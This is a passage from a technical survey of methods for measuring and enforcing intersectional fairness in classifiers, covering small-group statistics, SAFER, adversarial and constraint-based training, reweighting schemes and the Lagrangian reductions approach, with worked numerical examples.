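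*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulates the same problem with a model that recognises 85% of the positive examples in a large group and 70% in smaller ones. An uncorrected test detected this 15-point gap in 9% of cases when the small group had about 5 positive examples, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a companion simulation, the same test raised a false alarm in 7% of groups that had no gap, so with 5 examples it was close to useless, flagging groups with a real gap only slightly more often than groups without one.

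Group differences are harder to detect in tasks with many classes because the significance threshold must be corrected for more comparisons. Comparing every pair among 10 groups in each of 28 classes takes 1,260 comparisons, which raises the corrected threshold to about 4.1 standard errors.

### What to do with groups that are too small

Collecting more data is the best option, and often the most expensive. The new data has to come from the small groups, because another 10,000 randomly chosen people would add only about 10 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

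Merging groups is easy, but it can hide the results for the group that prompted the comparison. Suppose the developer merges groups B and C. Recall in class 3 becomes 45 out of 70, or 0.64, and the gap to group A shrinks from 0.30 to 0.16. Only three comparisons remain, so the threshold drops to 2.39 standard errors, but the new gap is 2.38 standard errors and still doesn't pass. The merge has hidden group C's recall of 0.50 without producing a significant result. Merging works well when the groups have similar results, but a developer with little data doesn't know whether they do. Choosing the categories in advance, for reasons unrelated to the results, at least prevents anyone from merging groups until a gap goes away.

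A developer can also use information from the rest of the data to steady the estimates for small groups. One version, which James Foulds and colleagues introduced, in effect adds invented observations to each group's counts. Adding 10 people, 8 of whom the model recognises, would move group C's class 3 recall from 0.50 (10 of 20) to 0.60 (18 of 30). But Němeček and colleagues warn that when there are many attributes, the result depends mostly on the invented observations.

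Another option is to leave out groups below some minimum size, but the people in them then get no protection, and they may be the people most at risk. Using overlapping groups reduces this problem. If the developer compares women with men, Black people with everyone else, and any combinations that are large enough, a Black woman over 60 still counts towards the figures for women and for Black people even when her own combination has only six members. The developer can then support fairness claims only about the broader groups, and the model can still treat smaller groups within them unfairly.

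An alternative for training is to generate artificial examples. In *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline*, Maheshwari (2024) created examples for a small group by combining and transforming examples from the broader groups that contain it. For Black women, for instance, the method uses examples of women and of Black people. This improved results for the worst-served groups. Artificial examples can't help with measurement, because they add no information about how the model treats real members of the group. Maheshwari also found that several fairness methods levelled down when applied to intersectional groups, which is a reason to report each group's recall as well as the gaps.

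Group labels are also often missing, since people skip questions about ethnicity or religion. Discarding everyone with an incomplete record shrinks the small groups further. Kim and colleagues instead use whatever is known about each person. Someone whose marital status is missing still counts in comparisons by sex and ethnicity, but not in any that involve marriage. When they removed 1% of the marital-status values from the Adult census data at random, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than one that needs complete records. This is a mild test, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who do, and many data sets are missing far more than 1% of the values.

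Whatever the developer chooses, an honest report describes small groups as unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gap, its confidence interval, the number of people in the group and the smallest gap detectable with the data. If a group is too small for any of this and someone suspects harm, evidence has to come from examining which inputs the model uses, how they relate to the sensitive attribute, and how the organisation makes its decisions.

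### Penalising only what exceeds chance

Small groups cause problems in training as well as in auditing. Many methods try to close every gap they measure. For example, *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) defines a group for every combination of attribute values, whether the group has 5 members or 5,000, and searches for models that do well on both prediction and fairness. If the gap for a group of 5 is noise, a network can learn to close it on the training data without treating new people any more equally. This is called fairness overfitting.

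*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training method that responds only to the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. The measure that goes with it applies the same idea. For example, the class 3 gap of 0.30 between groups A and C has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.53, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The measure counts this gap as 0.07, the distance from zero to the near end of the interval. If the interval included zero, the gap would count as zero. Averaging over all groups gives a score that noise inflates much less than it inflates an ordinary average of gaps.

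This score can't be used directly in training because it depends on yes-or-no predictions, which don't change smoothly with the network's weights. SAFER replaces it in several steps.

1. **Soft counts.** Each example contributes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The number comes from a steep S-shaped curve centred on the decision threshold, so a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.88 and a probability of 0.4 as 0.12. Using the raw probabilities would be misleading. If everyone in one group scored 0.6 and everyone in another 0.4, the raw averages would differ by 0.2, although the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

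2. **A test for each group.** SAFER compares each group $S$ with everyone outside it, $R$. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the (soft) numbers of people in $S$ whom the model accepts and rejects, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the same for $R$, and $p_S$, $p_R$ and $p$ the acceptance rates in $S$, in $R$ and overall. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better two separate rates explain the counts than one shared rate:

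$$\Lambda_S = 2\left[n_1 \ln\frac{p_S}{p} + n_0 \ln\frac{1-p_S}{1-p} + m_1 \ln\frac{p_R}{p} + m_0 \ln\frac{1-p_R}{1-p}\right]$$

3. **A threshold.** The square root of $\Lambda_S$ plays the same role as the gap divided by its standard error. Dividing the gap by it gives an effective standard error, and 1.96 times that is the size of gap that chance could plausibly produce.

4. **The gate.** The penalty grows with the amount by which the gap exceeds this threshold, and it fades almost to nothing when the gap is below it. During each update the threshold is held fixed, so the network can lower the penalty only by shrinking the gap and not by making the measurement noisier.

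5. **A small extra push.** Gaps near the threshold get only a weak push from the gate. SAFER therefore adds a tiny penalty on $\sqrt{\Lambda_S}$ for every group, with a weight of 0.003.

The total is added to the ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer sets.

Group C illustrates how the gate works, with whole counts used for simplicity. In class 3, the model correctly classifies 10 of the 20 members of group C and 155 of the 200 people in the other two groups, a gap of 0.275. The statistic $\Lambda$ is 6.4 and its square root is 2.5, so the threshold is 0.21. The gap exceeds the threshold by about 0.06, so the penalty acts at nearly full strength. In class 1, the gap is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.13, so the penalty on that gap acts at about 5% of full strength.

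SAFER would therefore act on the class 3 gap, which failed the corrected test above. SAFER keeps its training threshold at 1.96 however many groups and classes there are, so with 1,260 comparisons it would act on dozens of gaps that are due to chance alone.

The likelihood-ratio statistic matters most for tiny groups. If a model recognises all 4 members of a group, the usual formula gives that group's recall a standard error of zero, which makes the gap look far more certain than it is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes an experiment on the Adult data with a version of SAFER that used this formula. Groups with such extreme rates made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty.

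The main experiments used five tabular data sets, all with two labels, and a small neural network. The table gives the log loss (average cross-entropy on new data, lower is better) for the best model that roughly halved the excess gap left by ordinary training. The plain penalty adds up the squared gaps of all groups, whether or not those gaps are real.

| Data set | Training examples | Groups | Log loss, plain penalty | Log loss, SAFER |
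|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4,522 | 228 | 0.411 | 0.383 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2,483 | 35 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 0.536 | 0.535 |
| Taiwan credit default | 15,000 | 285 | 0.453 | 0.448 |
| US public health insurance | 25,000 | 71 | 0.522 | 0.520 |

SAFER did better on every dataset, but the improvement was clear only on Adult and, by a smaller margin, on COMPAS. However, in a smaller set of runs on Adult, reducing the excess gap from 0.041 to 0.005 raised log loss from 0.334 with ordinary training to 0.387.

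The gate helped most on German Credit, where the audit found an average of only 0.3 statistically significant gaps among about 31 groups after ordinary training. SAFER left the model nearly unchanged at weights up to 20. Without the gate, the log loss had risen to 0.69 by a weight of 20, no better than random guessing. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only at larger weights. Much of SAFER's advantage on those two data sets came from the soft counts.

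A simulation with known gaps gives the most direct evidence that ignoring noise wastes effort. In groups with about 6 positive examples, the plain penalty cut the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 points on new data. At a similar log loss, SAFER cut the gap by 9.8 and 7.1 points, respectively. In the groups with the strongest evidence of a gap, SAFER left an average excess of 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the plain penalty, though the differences were not statistically significant over ten runs.

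SAFER has two limitations for deep classifiers with many classes. First, it computes its statistics on the whole training set in every pass because counts from small batches are too unstable, but large image and language networks train on small batches. Second, its threshold is cautious, so a real gap in a group of 10 will usually fall below it, and SAFER will then do almost nothing to reduce that gap.

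### One adversary for many groups

Kim and colleagues leave out small groups and handle the many remaining groups all at once. Their method builds on adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. If it succeeds, the outputs differ between groups, and the classifier learns to make them more alike. (MIFair's mutual-information penalty also targets how much the predictions reveal about the group.) Standard adversarial training needs a separate discriminator for each group, which becomes impractical with hundreds of groups.

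The doubly regressing method starts with a list of groups: every single attribute value, every pair of values, and every full combination that contains more than a chosen share of the data. Each person $i$ gets a row of numbers $c_i$, one for each group, with 1 for a member and −1 for a non-member. A missing label gives 0. The method then trains two things against the classifier. One is a single discriminator $g$, which turns the classifier's output $f_i$ into a number. The other is a set of weights $v$, one for each group, which combine a person's memberships into a single number $t_i = v \cdot c_i$. Together they try to make the following score as large as possible, and the classifier tries to make it small while still predicting well. Kim and colleagues write the score in a longer form that simplifies to

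$$\frac{2\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\, g(f_i)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of the $t_i$. This is twice the slope of a line that predicts $g(f_i)$ from $t_i$. If $v$ puts all its weight on one group, $t_i$ is 1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and the score is exactly the difference between their average values of $g$. Since $v$ is free to pick any group, the maximum score is at least as large as the biggest such difference for any group on the list. Pushing the maximum down therefore pushes down the worst gap. In the experiments $v$ did end up concentrated on almost a single group, so the method in effect hunts for the worst-treated group and corrects it. Raising the number of possible groups from 16 to 16,384 increased the running time by only 27%.

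Small groups are left out because a gap measured in the training data can understate the gap in the population, and the bound on this error depends on the size of the smallest group. Ignoring some slowly changing terms, the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of groups}) / \text{size of the smallest group}}$. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises this bound by about 40%, while shrinking the smallest group from 100 people to 1 makes it ten times as large. Including a single tiny group can therefore make the guarantee useless for all the groups.

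The main tests covered four data sets with two labels each:

| Data set | Examples | Combinations present | Combinations with at most 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 60,420 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3,365 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities (violent crime) | 1,994 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

On Adult and the Dutch census, the method did about as well as simpler penalties on single attributes or on the worst combination. It did slightly better on CivilComments, and on Communities it was clearly better at improving fairness for single attributes. But the minimum group size for Communities was 1% of the data, so the list included at most five full combinations, and the protection came almost entirely from single attributes and pairs.

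Kim and colleagues also sorted groups by size and compared their gaps before and after fair training. Large groups consistently benefited, and medium groups benefited if the minimum size was not too high. For small groups, the benefit was near zero or negative, even when the minimum was low enough to include them. They advise choosing a moderate minimum and accepting that the method guarantees nothing for the smallest groups.

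Their main measure of intersectional fairness favors this approach because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. A group with 1% of the people and a gap of 50 points scores 0.005. Kim and colleagues give an example with four groups of 10 people each, in which the model accepts 90% of two groups and 10% of the other two. The worst intersectional score is only 0.10, even though acceptance rates differ by 80 points along one attribute. They use the example to argue for checking single attributes as well, but it is an equally good argument for reporting unweighted gaps.

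No test combined many classes with many groups. The only test with more than two classes used the Communities dataset, with five classes and one binary attribute based on the share of residents who don't speak English well. Ordinary training had an accuracy of 45.7% and a largest demographic parity gap of 0.108 across the classes. The doubly regressing method reduced the gap to 0.054, but its accuracy was only 38.0%. An earlier method built for many classes did slightly worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 36.5% and a gap of 0.056.

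### Exact limits through optimisation

A penalty only encourages small gaps. Němeček and colleagues impose hard limits with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here those unknowns are the model's predictions, 0 or 1 for each training example. Their limit follows a definition by Kearns and colleagues. In its version for false positives, which is the one they use in training, a group $S$ must satisfy

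$$P(S, Y=0)\cdot\left|P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, S)\right| \le \gamma$$

so the gap in false positive rates, multiplied by the group's share of the data, can't exceed $\gamma$.

The solver adds fairness limits only as they are needed, because one of the data sets has 56 million possible groups (combinations of attribute values), too many to write a limit for each. It first looks for an accurate classifier with no fairness limits. Each time it finds a candidate, a separate search looks for a group that breaks the fairness limit. If there is one, the solver adds a limit for that group alone, which rules out the candidate, and continues. It stops when it finds no better candidate that meets the limits, or when time runs out.

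Němeček and colleagues used five data sets from the 2018 US census survey of California, with 4 to 12 sensitive attributes and two labels. In each run they trained a linear classifier on 10,000 people for up to four hours and tested it on 10,000 others. They set $\gamma$ to 0.01 on four data sets and 0.005 on the fifth. The solver used at most 47 group limits in any run. The models met $\gamma$ almost exactly on the training data and lost little accuracy. On the test data the largest violation was slightly above $\gamma$, usually less than $1.5\gamma$.

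So few limits are enough partly because $\gamma$ loosens the limits on small groups. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, a group whose true negatives make up 5% of the data can have a false positive rate 20 percentage points from the average, and a group whose true negatives make up less than 1% faces no limit at all. A developer who wants to protect small groups would have to lower $\gamma$, which would mean enforcing limits on noisy estimates.

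For deep networks, Němeček and colleagues' search for the most unfairly treated group may be more useful than their training method. The search needs only the predictions and the sensitive attributes, so it works equally well on the outputs of an image or text classifier. The training method is infeasible for deep networks because the solver has to handle every weight and every example at once, and even the linear models were given hours to train. Kearns and colleagues had earlier proposed a game between a learner, which trains a classifier, and an auditor, which looks for the most unfairly treated group. On the same data, Němeček and colleagues' search consistently found groups with notably larger violations than this auditor did, so the auditor can pass a model that exceeds its fairness limit.

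## Weighting examples by class and group

Weighting takes far less computation than exact optimisation and works with any network. The developer multiplies each example's loss by a number that depends on its class and group, then trains as usual. The hard parts are choosing the numbers and making sure they still have an effect at the end of training.

### Fixed weights from counts

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the simplest scheme in 2012. It gives one weight to each cell, the set of examples that share a true class $y$ and a group $a$:

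$$w_{y,a} = \frac{n_y \, n_a}{N \, n_{y,a}}$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of examples in the class, $n_a$ the number in the group, $n_{y,a}$ the number in the cell and $N$ the total. If class and group were unrelated, the cell would hold about $n_y n_a / N$ examples. Cells with fewer examples get a weight above 1, and cells with more get a weight below 1.

Suppose the training data for groups A, B and C have the same make-up as the 1,000 people in the earlier example. Class 2 has 480 people and group C has 100, so group C would have 48 people in class 2 if class and group were unrelated. It has only 30, so each of them gets a weight of 48/30, or 1.6.

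| Weight (people) | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.20 (150) | 0.96 (300) | 0.88 (150) |
| Group B | 0.90 (100) | 0.96 (150) | 1.32 (50) |
| Group C | 0.60 (50) | 1.60 (30) | 1.10 (20) |

After weighting, all three groups have the same mix of classes (30%, 48% and 22%), so a network no longer lowers its loss by favouring the classes that are common in a person's group.

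Errors can still differ between groups. The scheme leaves group sizes unchanged, so group C still has only 10% of the total weight. Its recall in class 1 was 10 points below group A's, yet its class 1 examples get the lowest weight in the table because there are more of them than expected. The formula does not account for how hard a cell is to classify.

Fixed weights can even widen a gap in recall. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested them on the Adult income data with logistic regression. The demographic parity gap between women and men fell from 16.3 points to 8.0, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 9.1 to 15.0. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern. The weights make the few high-earning women count for more, and they probably overcorrect, so that the model recognises high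 earners more often among women than among men.

### Drawing equally from every cell

A stronger option is to fill each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every cell. Drawing an example twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight, so equal sampling amounts to a weight of $N/(KG\,n_{y,a})$ for $K$ classes and $G$ groups. In the example, the weights range from 0.37 for group A in class 2 to 5.56 for group C in class 3, and group C's share of the total weight rises from 10% to a third.

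The drawback is that examples in small cells are repeated many times. In 1,000 draws, each of group C's 20 people in class 3 appears 5.6 times on average. After 30 such rounds, the network has processed each of those 20 faces about 167 times. It can learn to recognise those particular faces, which leads to fairness overfitting.

Very uneven weights also make the training loss noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 people, it is 967 with the count-based weights and 517 with equal sampling. Equal sampling also trains the network as if each class made up a third of the population, so the network will tend to predict class 3 too often.

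Cutting every cell to the size of the smallest avoids the repetition but would discard 820 of the 1,000 people. Roh and colleagues tried a milder version, cutting each group to the size of the smallest group, and a network's accuracy at predicting sex from a face fell from 89% to 59%.

### Weights that follow the model's errors

Adaptive methods measure the gaps during training and adjust the weights in response. Three methods published between 2019 and 2023 illustrate the main designs.

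**Label bias correction** starts from a theory about where unfairness comes from. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that fair labels exist but that someone recorded slightly biased ones, staying as close to the fair labels as the bias allowed. Under that assumption, training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair ones. For a person in group $a$ with label $y$, the weight takes the form

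$$w_{y,a} = \frac{e^{\lambda_{y,a}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda_{y',a}}}$$

All the coefficients $\lambda$ start at zero, so every example has the same weight. If group C receives class 3 less often than people overall, its coefficient for that class rises in proportion to the shortfall. If that coefficient reaches 0.5 while the others are still zero, group C's class 3 examples count 36% more than before and its other examples count 18% less. The method then retrains the model and repeats the process. For someone who belongs to several groups, the method adds the groups' coefficients.

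The weights for a group's classes always add up to 1. This suits demographic parity, which concerns the mix of predictions within each group, but not equal recall. Group C has the lowest recall in all three classes, but raising all three of its coefficients by the same amount leaves its weights unchanged.

Jiang and Nachum's clearest demonstration uses images of handwritten digits, with ten classes and no groups. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", then set the method to make the model predict "2" for 10% of images. Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with the weights and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. The weights are meant to undo label bias, which is absent where the labels are accurate.

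**FairBatch** changes how many examples of each cell go into a batch. It keeps each class's share of the batch fixed and, within the class, moves places towards the group with the higher loss. In ordinary batches, 22% of the examples come from class 3: 15% from group A, 5% from group B and 2% from group C. Class 3 has the largest gap, so FairBatch would adjust it first. Moving half a point from A to B and half a point from B to C gives shares of 14.5%, 5% and 2.5%. After ten such steps, group C would have 7%, and each of its 20 people would appear 3.5 times as often as before. These shares cannot fall below zero, whereas FairGrad's weights can become negative.

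With many groups, comparing every pair is slow, so Roh and colleagues compare only neighbours in a list: the first group with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Small differences can then add up, so with ten groups and neighbours at most 2 points apart, the first and last could differ by 18. Roh and colleagues prove convergence only when there is a single gap to close.

FairBatch also adjusts only the worst class at each update. If a developer with 28 classes fine-tunes for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and updates once per epoch, at least 18 classes keep their original shares. More frequent updates would allow more classes to be adjusted, although the largest measured gap will often be in the smallest cell, where measurements are noisiest.

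Hu and colleagues propose **priority reweighing**, which sets weights in two stages. For equal recall, it multiplies each cell's weight by the recall for the whole class divided by the cell's recall. In class 3, the model recognises 75% of all people but only 50% of group C, so group C's weight rises by half, while group A's falls by 6%. A smoothing constant can make these changes smaller.

Within each cell, the method then gives more weight to people near the decision boundary, because a small change in the model or the data can flip their predictions. Each person's weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. With $\eta$ at 1.2, which worked well on Adult, someone at 0.55 gets 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.95. A person whose true class is positive but who scores 0.05 is badly misclassified, yet gets the same weight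 as the person at 0.95. With three or more classes there is no single threshold at 0.5. The gap between the two highest probabilities is a natural substitute for $\phi$, but Hu and colleagues' experiments use only two labels.

The table compares the updates for 28 classes and 10 groups.

| Method | Numbers to adjust | Each update | Published algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias correction | 280 coefficients | Changes all of them, then retrains the model | Two classes, any number of groups |
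| FairBatch | 252 batch shares | Changes the shares in the worst class | Two classes and two groups, with a short note on extending it |
| Priority reweighing | 280 cell weights and one weight per example | Changes all of them, then continues training | Two classes and two groups |

All three can reduce gaps on small tabular problems. Hu and colleagues measured the equal opportunity gap on Adult, in percentage points:

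| Method | Gap on training data | Gap on test data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.32 | 9.13 | 84.5% |
| FairBatch | 0.37 | 2.18 | 83.9% |
| Label bias correction | 0.01 | 1.19 | 84.4% |
| Priority reweighing | 0.02 | 0.08 | 84.3% |

FairBatch and label bias correction show some fairness overfitting, while priority reweighing seems to avoid it. But the Adult dataset contains fewer than 1,800 high-income women. Even if all of them were in the test set, the standard error of their recall would be about 1.2 points, so a gap of 0.08 must be partly due to chance.

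The ranking is also less clear in deep networks. On a face task and a text task, each with two labels, Hu and colleagues found the three methods within about two points of one another, and priority reweighing's result on the text task varied by nearly that much between runs. Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), in *FORML*, had less success with label bias correction. When they trained an image network to predict "attractive" in celebrity photos, the recall gap between women and men was 24.6 points with the method and 24.9 without it. With their own method, which learns a weight for each example from its effect on a held-out set, the gap was 22.3 points, but all three figures have standard errors above 1.4 points.

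### Why weights can stop working

Network size partly explains this disappointing record. A large enough network can classify every training example correctly, and after that, the example weights have less and less effect.

A model with one input shows why weighting has less effect later in training. Suppose the rare class lies at $x = +1$, the common class lies at $x = -1$, and the model's score is $sx + b$, with positive scores meaning the rare class. With equal weights, the boundary is at zero, halfway between them. Suppose the rare class instead has a weight of 5.56, the one that equal sampling gives group C in class 3. If $s$ is 2, the best boundary moves about half the way from zero to the common class, leaving much more room for new examples of the rare class. If $s$ is 20, it moves only 4% of the way. The model already classifies both points correctly, so increasing $s$ always lowers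 the loss, whatever the weights. As training continues, $s$ keeps growing and the boundary drifts back to the middle.

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) reviews proofs that weighting examples changes how fast training converges, but not the solution it converges to, for linear models that can separate the training data. It also cites experiments in which weighting affected larger deep networks less than smaller ones.

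The example also suggests two remedies. Early stopping ends training while $s$ is still small. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, prevents $s$ from growing without limit. Both leave some training examples with a noticeable loss, so the weights on those examples still affect training. Either remedy may lower accuracy, and the developer has to choose the stopping point or the penalty by checking recall on held-out members of each cell.

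Short fine-tuning may act as unintended early stopping. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained the last layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps, and it still had not reached the solution that the theory predicts. Stopping before that solution may be why adaptive weights had some effect in Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned networks.

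Adaptive methods have a separate problem when the model fits the training data, because the gaps they respond to disappear. When recall is 100% in every cell, label bias correction has no shortfall to correct. FairBatch adjusts the shares by a fixed step however small the difference in loss, so it keeps responding to differences that no longer matter. Jiang and Nachum suggest measuring the gaps on held-out data, which avoids this, but group C in class 3 has few people who could be held out from training.

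### Retraining only the last layer

Recent work mostly applies example weights when retraining only the last layer. The developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on new examples. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the full network, so it often can't fit all of them, and the example weights keep their effect.

Reducing the number of parameters also makes it practical to learn a weight for each example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each weight affects the model's performance, which requires inverting a matrix that would be far too large if it covered the whole network.

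Hill and colleagues studied why retraining the last layer helps the worst-served cell. They tested an image network (ResNet-50) and a text network (BERT), varying the size of the small cells from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones. Retraining brought clear gains only when the held-out examples were better balanced than the original training data. With the same imbalance in both, it did no better than ordinary training. The developer therefore still has to balance or weight the cells.

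They also compared ways of balancing classes during full training. On celebrity photos, weighting the rarer class more heavily left the worst cell with very poor recall, and retraining the last layer with balanced classes brought it back to about the level of the best fully trained model. The exception was MultiNLI, the only task with three classes, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary training gave the worst cell higher recall there than any version of last-layer retraining did, and making the cells fully equal in size lowered that cell's recall.

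Count-based weights can also be too weak when there are few held-out examples. Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that equalises the two error rates for a linear classifier with two classes and a squared loss. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the $n$ examples, and the features have $d$ dimensions, the best weight is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}$$

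The formula's first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per dimension, that ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. In real networks most dimensions carry little information, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the dimensions needed to explain 99% of the variation, and a task on celebrity photos needed 3. With 20 examples for retraining, the formula gave a weight of 5.3, which did much better for the worse-served class than the ratio of 3.8.

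The formula works only if $\delta$ is less than $2\pi$, so the rare class needs more than $d/2$ examples. With fewer, no weight can equalise the error rates. A developer who held out a fifth of the data for groups A, B and C would have only four members of group C in class 3. If the two-class rule roughly holds for one cell among nine, weighting could equalise recall for that cell only if the features had fewer than eight useful dimensions.

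## Turning fairness constraints into a training loop

The weighting methods described so far start from a formula for the weights, whereas a constrained method derives the weights from the result the developer wants, such as "no group's recall may fall more than 5 points below the overall recall".

### A price on each gap

Write $\text{err}(\theta)$ for the share of people whom a network with weights $\theta$ misclassifies, $g_k(\theta)$ for the size of gap number $k$, and $\xi$ for the tolerance. The developer wants to solve

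$$\min_\theta \; \text{err}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\theta) \le \xi \;\text{ for every } k$$

Gradient descent can't handle a list of limits directly, so the usual approach folds them into a single formula, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \text{err}(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k \,\big(g_k(\theta) - \xi\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight of the penalty on one gap. In the example with groups A, B and C, group C's recall in class 3 is 0.25 below the overall recall for that class, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 by 0.20. Suppose another model has an error of 19% instead of 18%, but a shortfall of only 0.15, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.10. Each model's score is its error plus the multiplier times this excess, and lower is better. At a multiplier of 0.05, the original model scores 0.190 and the alternative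 0.195, so the original is better. At 0.5, they score 0.28 and 0.24, so the alternative is better. The scores are equal at a multiplier of 0.1.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training loop searches for it by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the multipliers fixed and update the network to lower $L$.
2. Hold the network fixed, measure every gap, and set $\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda (g_k - \xi)\big)$.

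With a rate $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.1, the multiplier on group C's shortfall rises by 0.02 per round and passes 0.1 in the sixth round. Training then switches to the alternative model. Its shortfall still exceeds the tolerance by 0.10, so the multiplier keeps rising, now by 0.01 per round. The multiplier falls only when the shortfall drops below the tolerance of 0.05.

The literature treats this as a game in which one player chooses the network to minimize $L$ and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. The loop has converged when neither player can improve its result by changing only its own choice. At that point, each gap is either below its limit, with a multiplier of zero, or exactly at its limit.

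Like the score behind SAFER, errors and recalls depend on yes-or-no predictions, so they give the network no useful gradient. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) builds on earlier work that replaces them with a smooth substitute, such as cross-entropy, only when updating the network. The multiplier updates still use the real counts, so a small substitute loss doesn't count as a small gap.

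### Fair classification as a series of ordinary problems

The best-known version of the loop needs no new training code. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that with two classes, the network's step is weighted classification with some labels changed.

For fixed multipliers, each possible prediction for a person has a cost: 1 if it is wrong, plus or minus an amount that depends on the person's group. For demographic parity, the cost of accepting someone from group $a$ is

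$$\mathbf{1}\{Y \ne 1\} + \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}$$

where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data. Here $\lambda_a$ is positive if the model accepts the group too often and negative if it accepts the group too rarely. Rejecting costs 1 if the person is qualified and 0 otherwise. The training label becomes the cheaper prediction, and the weight becomes the difference between the two costs.

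Take a pool of applicants that is 80% majority and 20% minority, with multipliers of 0.25 and −0.25:

| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, qualified | 0.31 | 1 | accept | 0.69 |
| Majority, unqualified | 1.31 | 0 | reject | 1.31 |
| Minority, qualified | −1.25 | 1 | accept | 2.25 |
| Minority, unqualified | −0.25 | 0 | accept | 0.25 |

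The label in the last row has changed. The pressure to accept more minority applicants now outweighs the penalty for an error, so the algorithm trains on the applicants in that row as if they were qualified.

This trick requires two classes, because then only the difference between the two costs matters, and one label with one weight can record it. With three classes, suppose predicting "young" costs 0, "middle-aged" 0.1 and "old" 1. The label should be "young", but no single weight fits, because 0.1 greatly understates the cost of "old" and 1 greatly overstates the cost of "middle-aged".

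Agarwal and colleagues set the multipliers with a rule called exponentiated gradient. The algorithm keeps a running total of how far each gap has exceeded its limit, then divides a fixed budget $B$ among the gaps in proportion to the exponentials of those totals, leaving a little unassigned. Constraints that the models keep breaking therefore quickly receive more of the budget.

Each round trains a new classifier, and the final system keeps all of them, picking one at random to classify each person. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture comes close to the lowest error the constraints allow, provided that each round finds the best classifier for its weights. That assumption is reasonable for logistic regression, but nobody can check it for a deep network.

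*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) removed the assumption for one type of network, proving that plain gradient steps reach a nearly optimal solution that nearly meets the constraints. But this network is very different from the ones people fine-tune. It has two layers and only two labels, must be extremely wide, and stays close to its random starting weights, where it behaves almost like a linear model.

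In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on four tabular data sets, the mixture matched or beat the alternatives. Count-based weights often left substantial gaps. Adjusting each group's threshold after training removed the gaps, but sometimes with more errors. For a developer who wants one model, they suggest training a classifier for each point on a grid of multiplier values and picking the best. The grid has one dimension for each independent fairness equation. Two classes and four groups already require three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they say takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

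### Deriving FairGrad's weights

FairGrad (Maheshwari and Perrot) applies the same Lagrangian to a single network with any number of classes. Equal overall accuracy is the simplest fairness constraint to work through, but it is a poor target in practice.

Let $e_a$ be group $a$'s error rate and $p_a$ its share of the data. FairGrad defines a fairness level for each group, which is positive if the group does better than average:

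$$F_a = \text{err} - e_a$$

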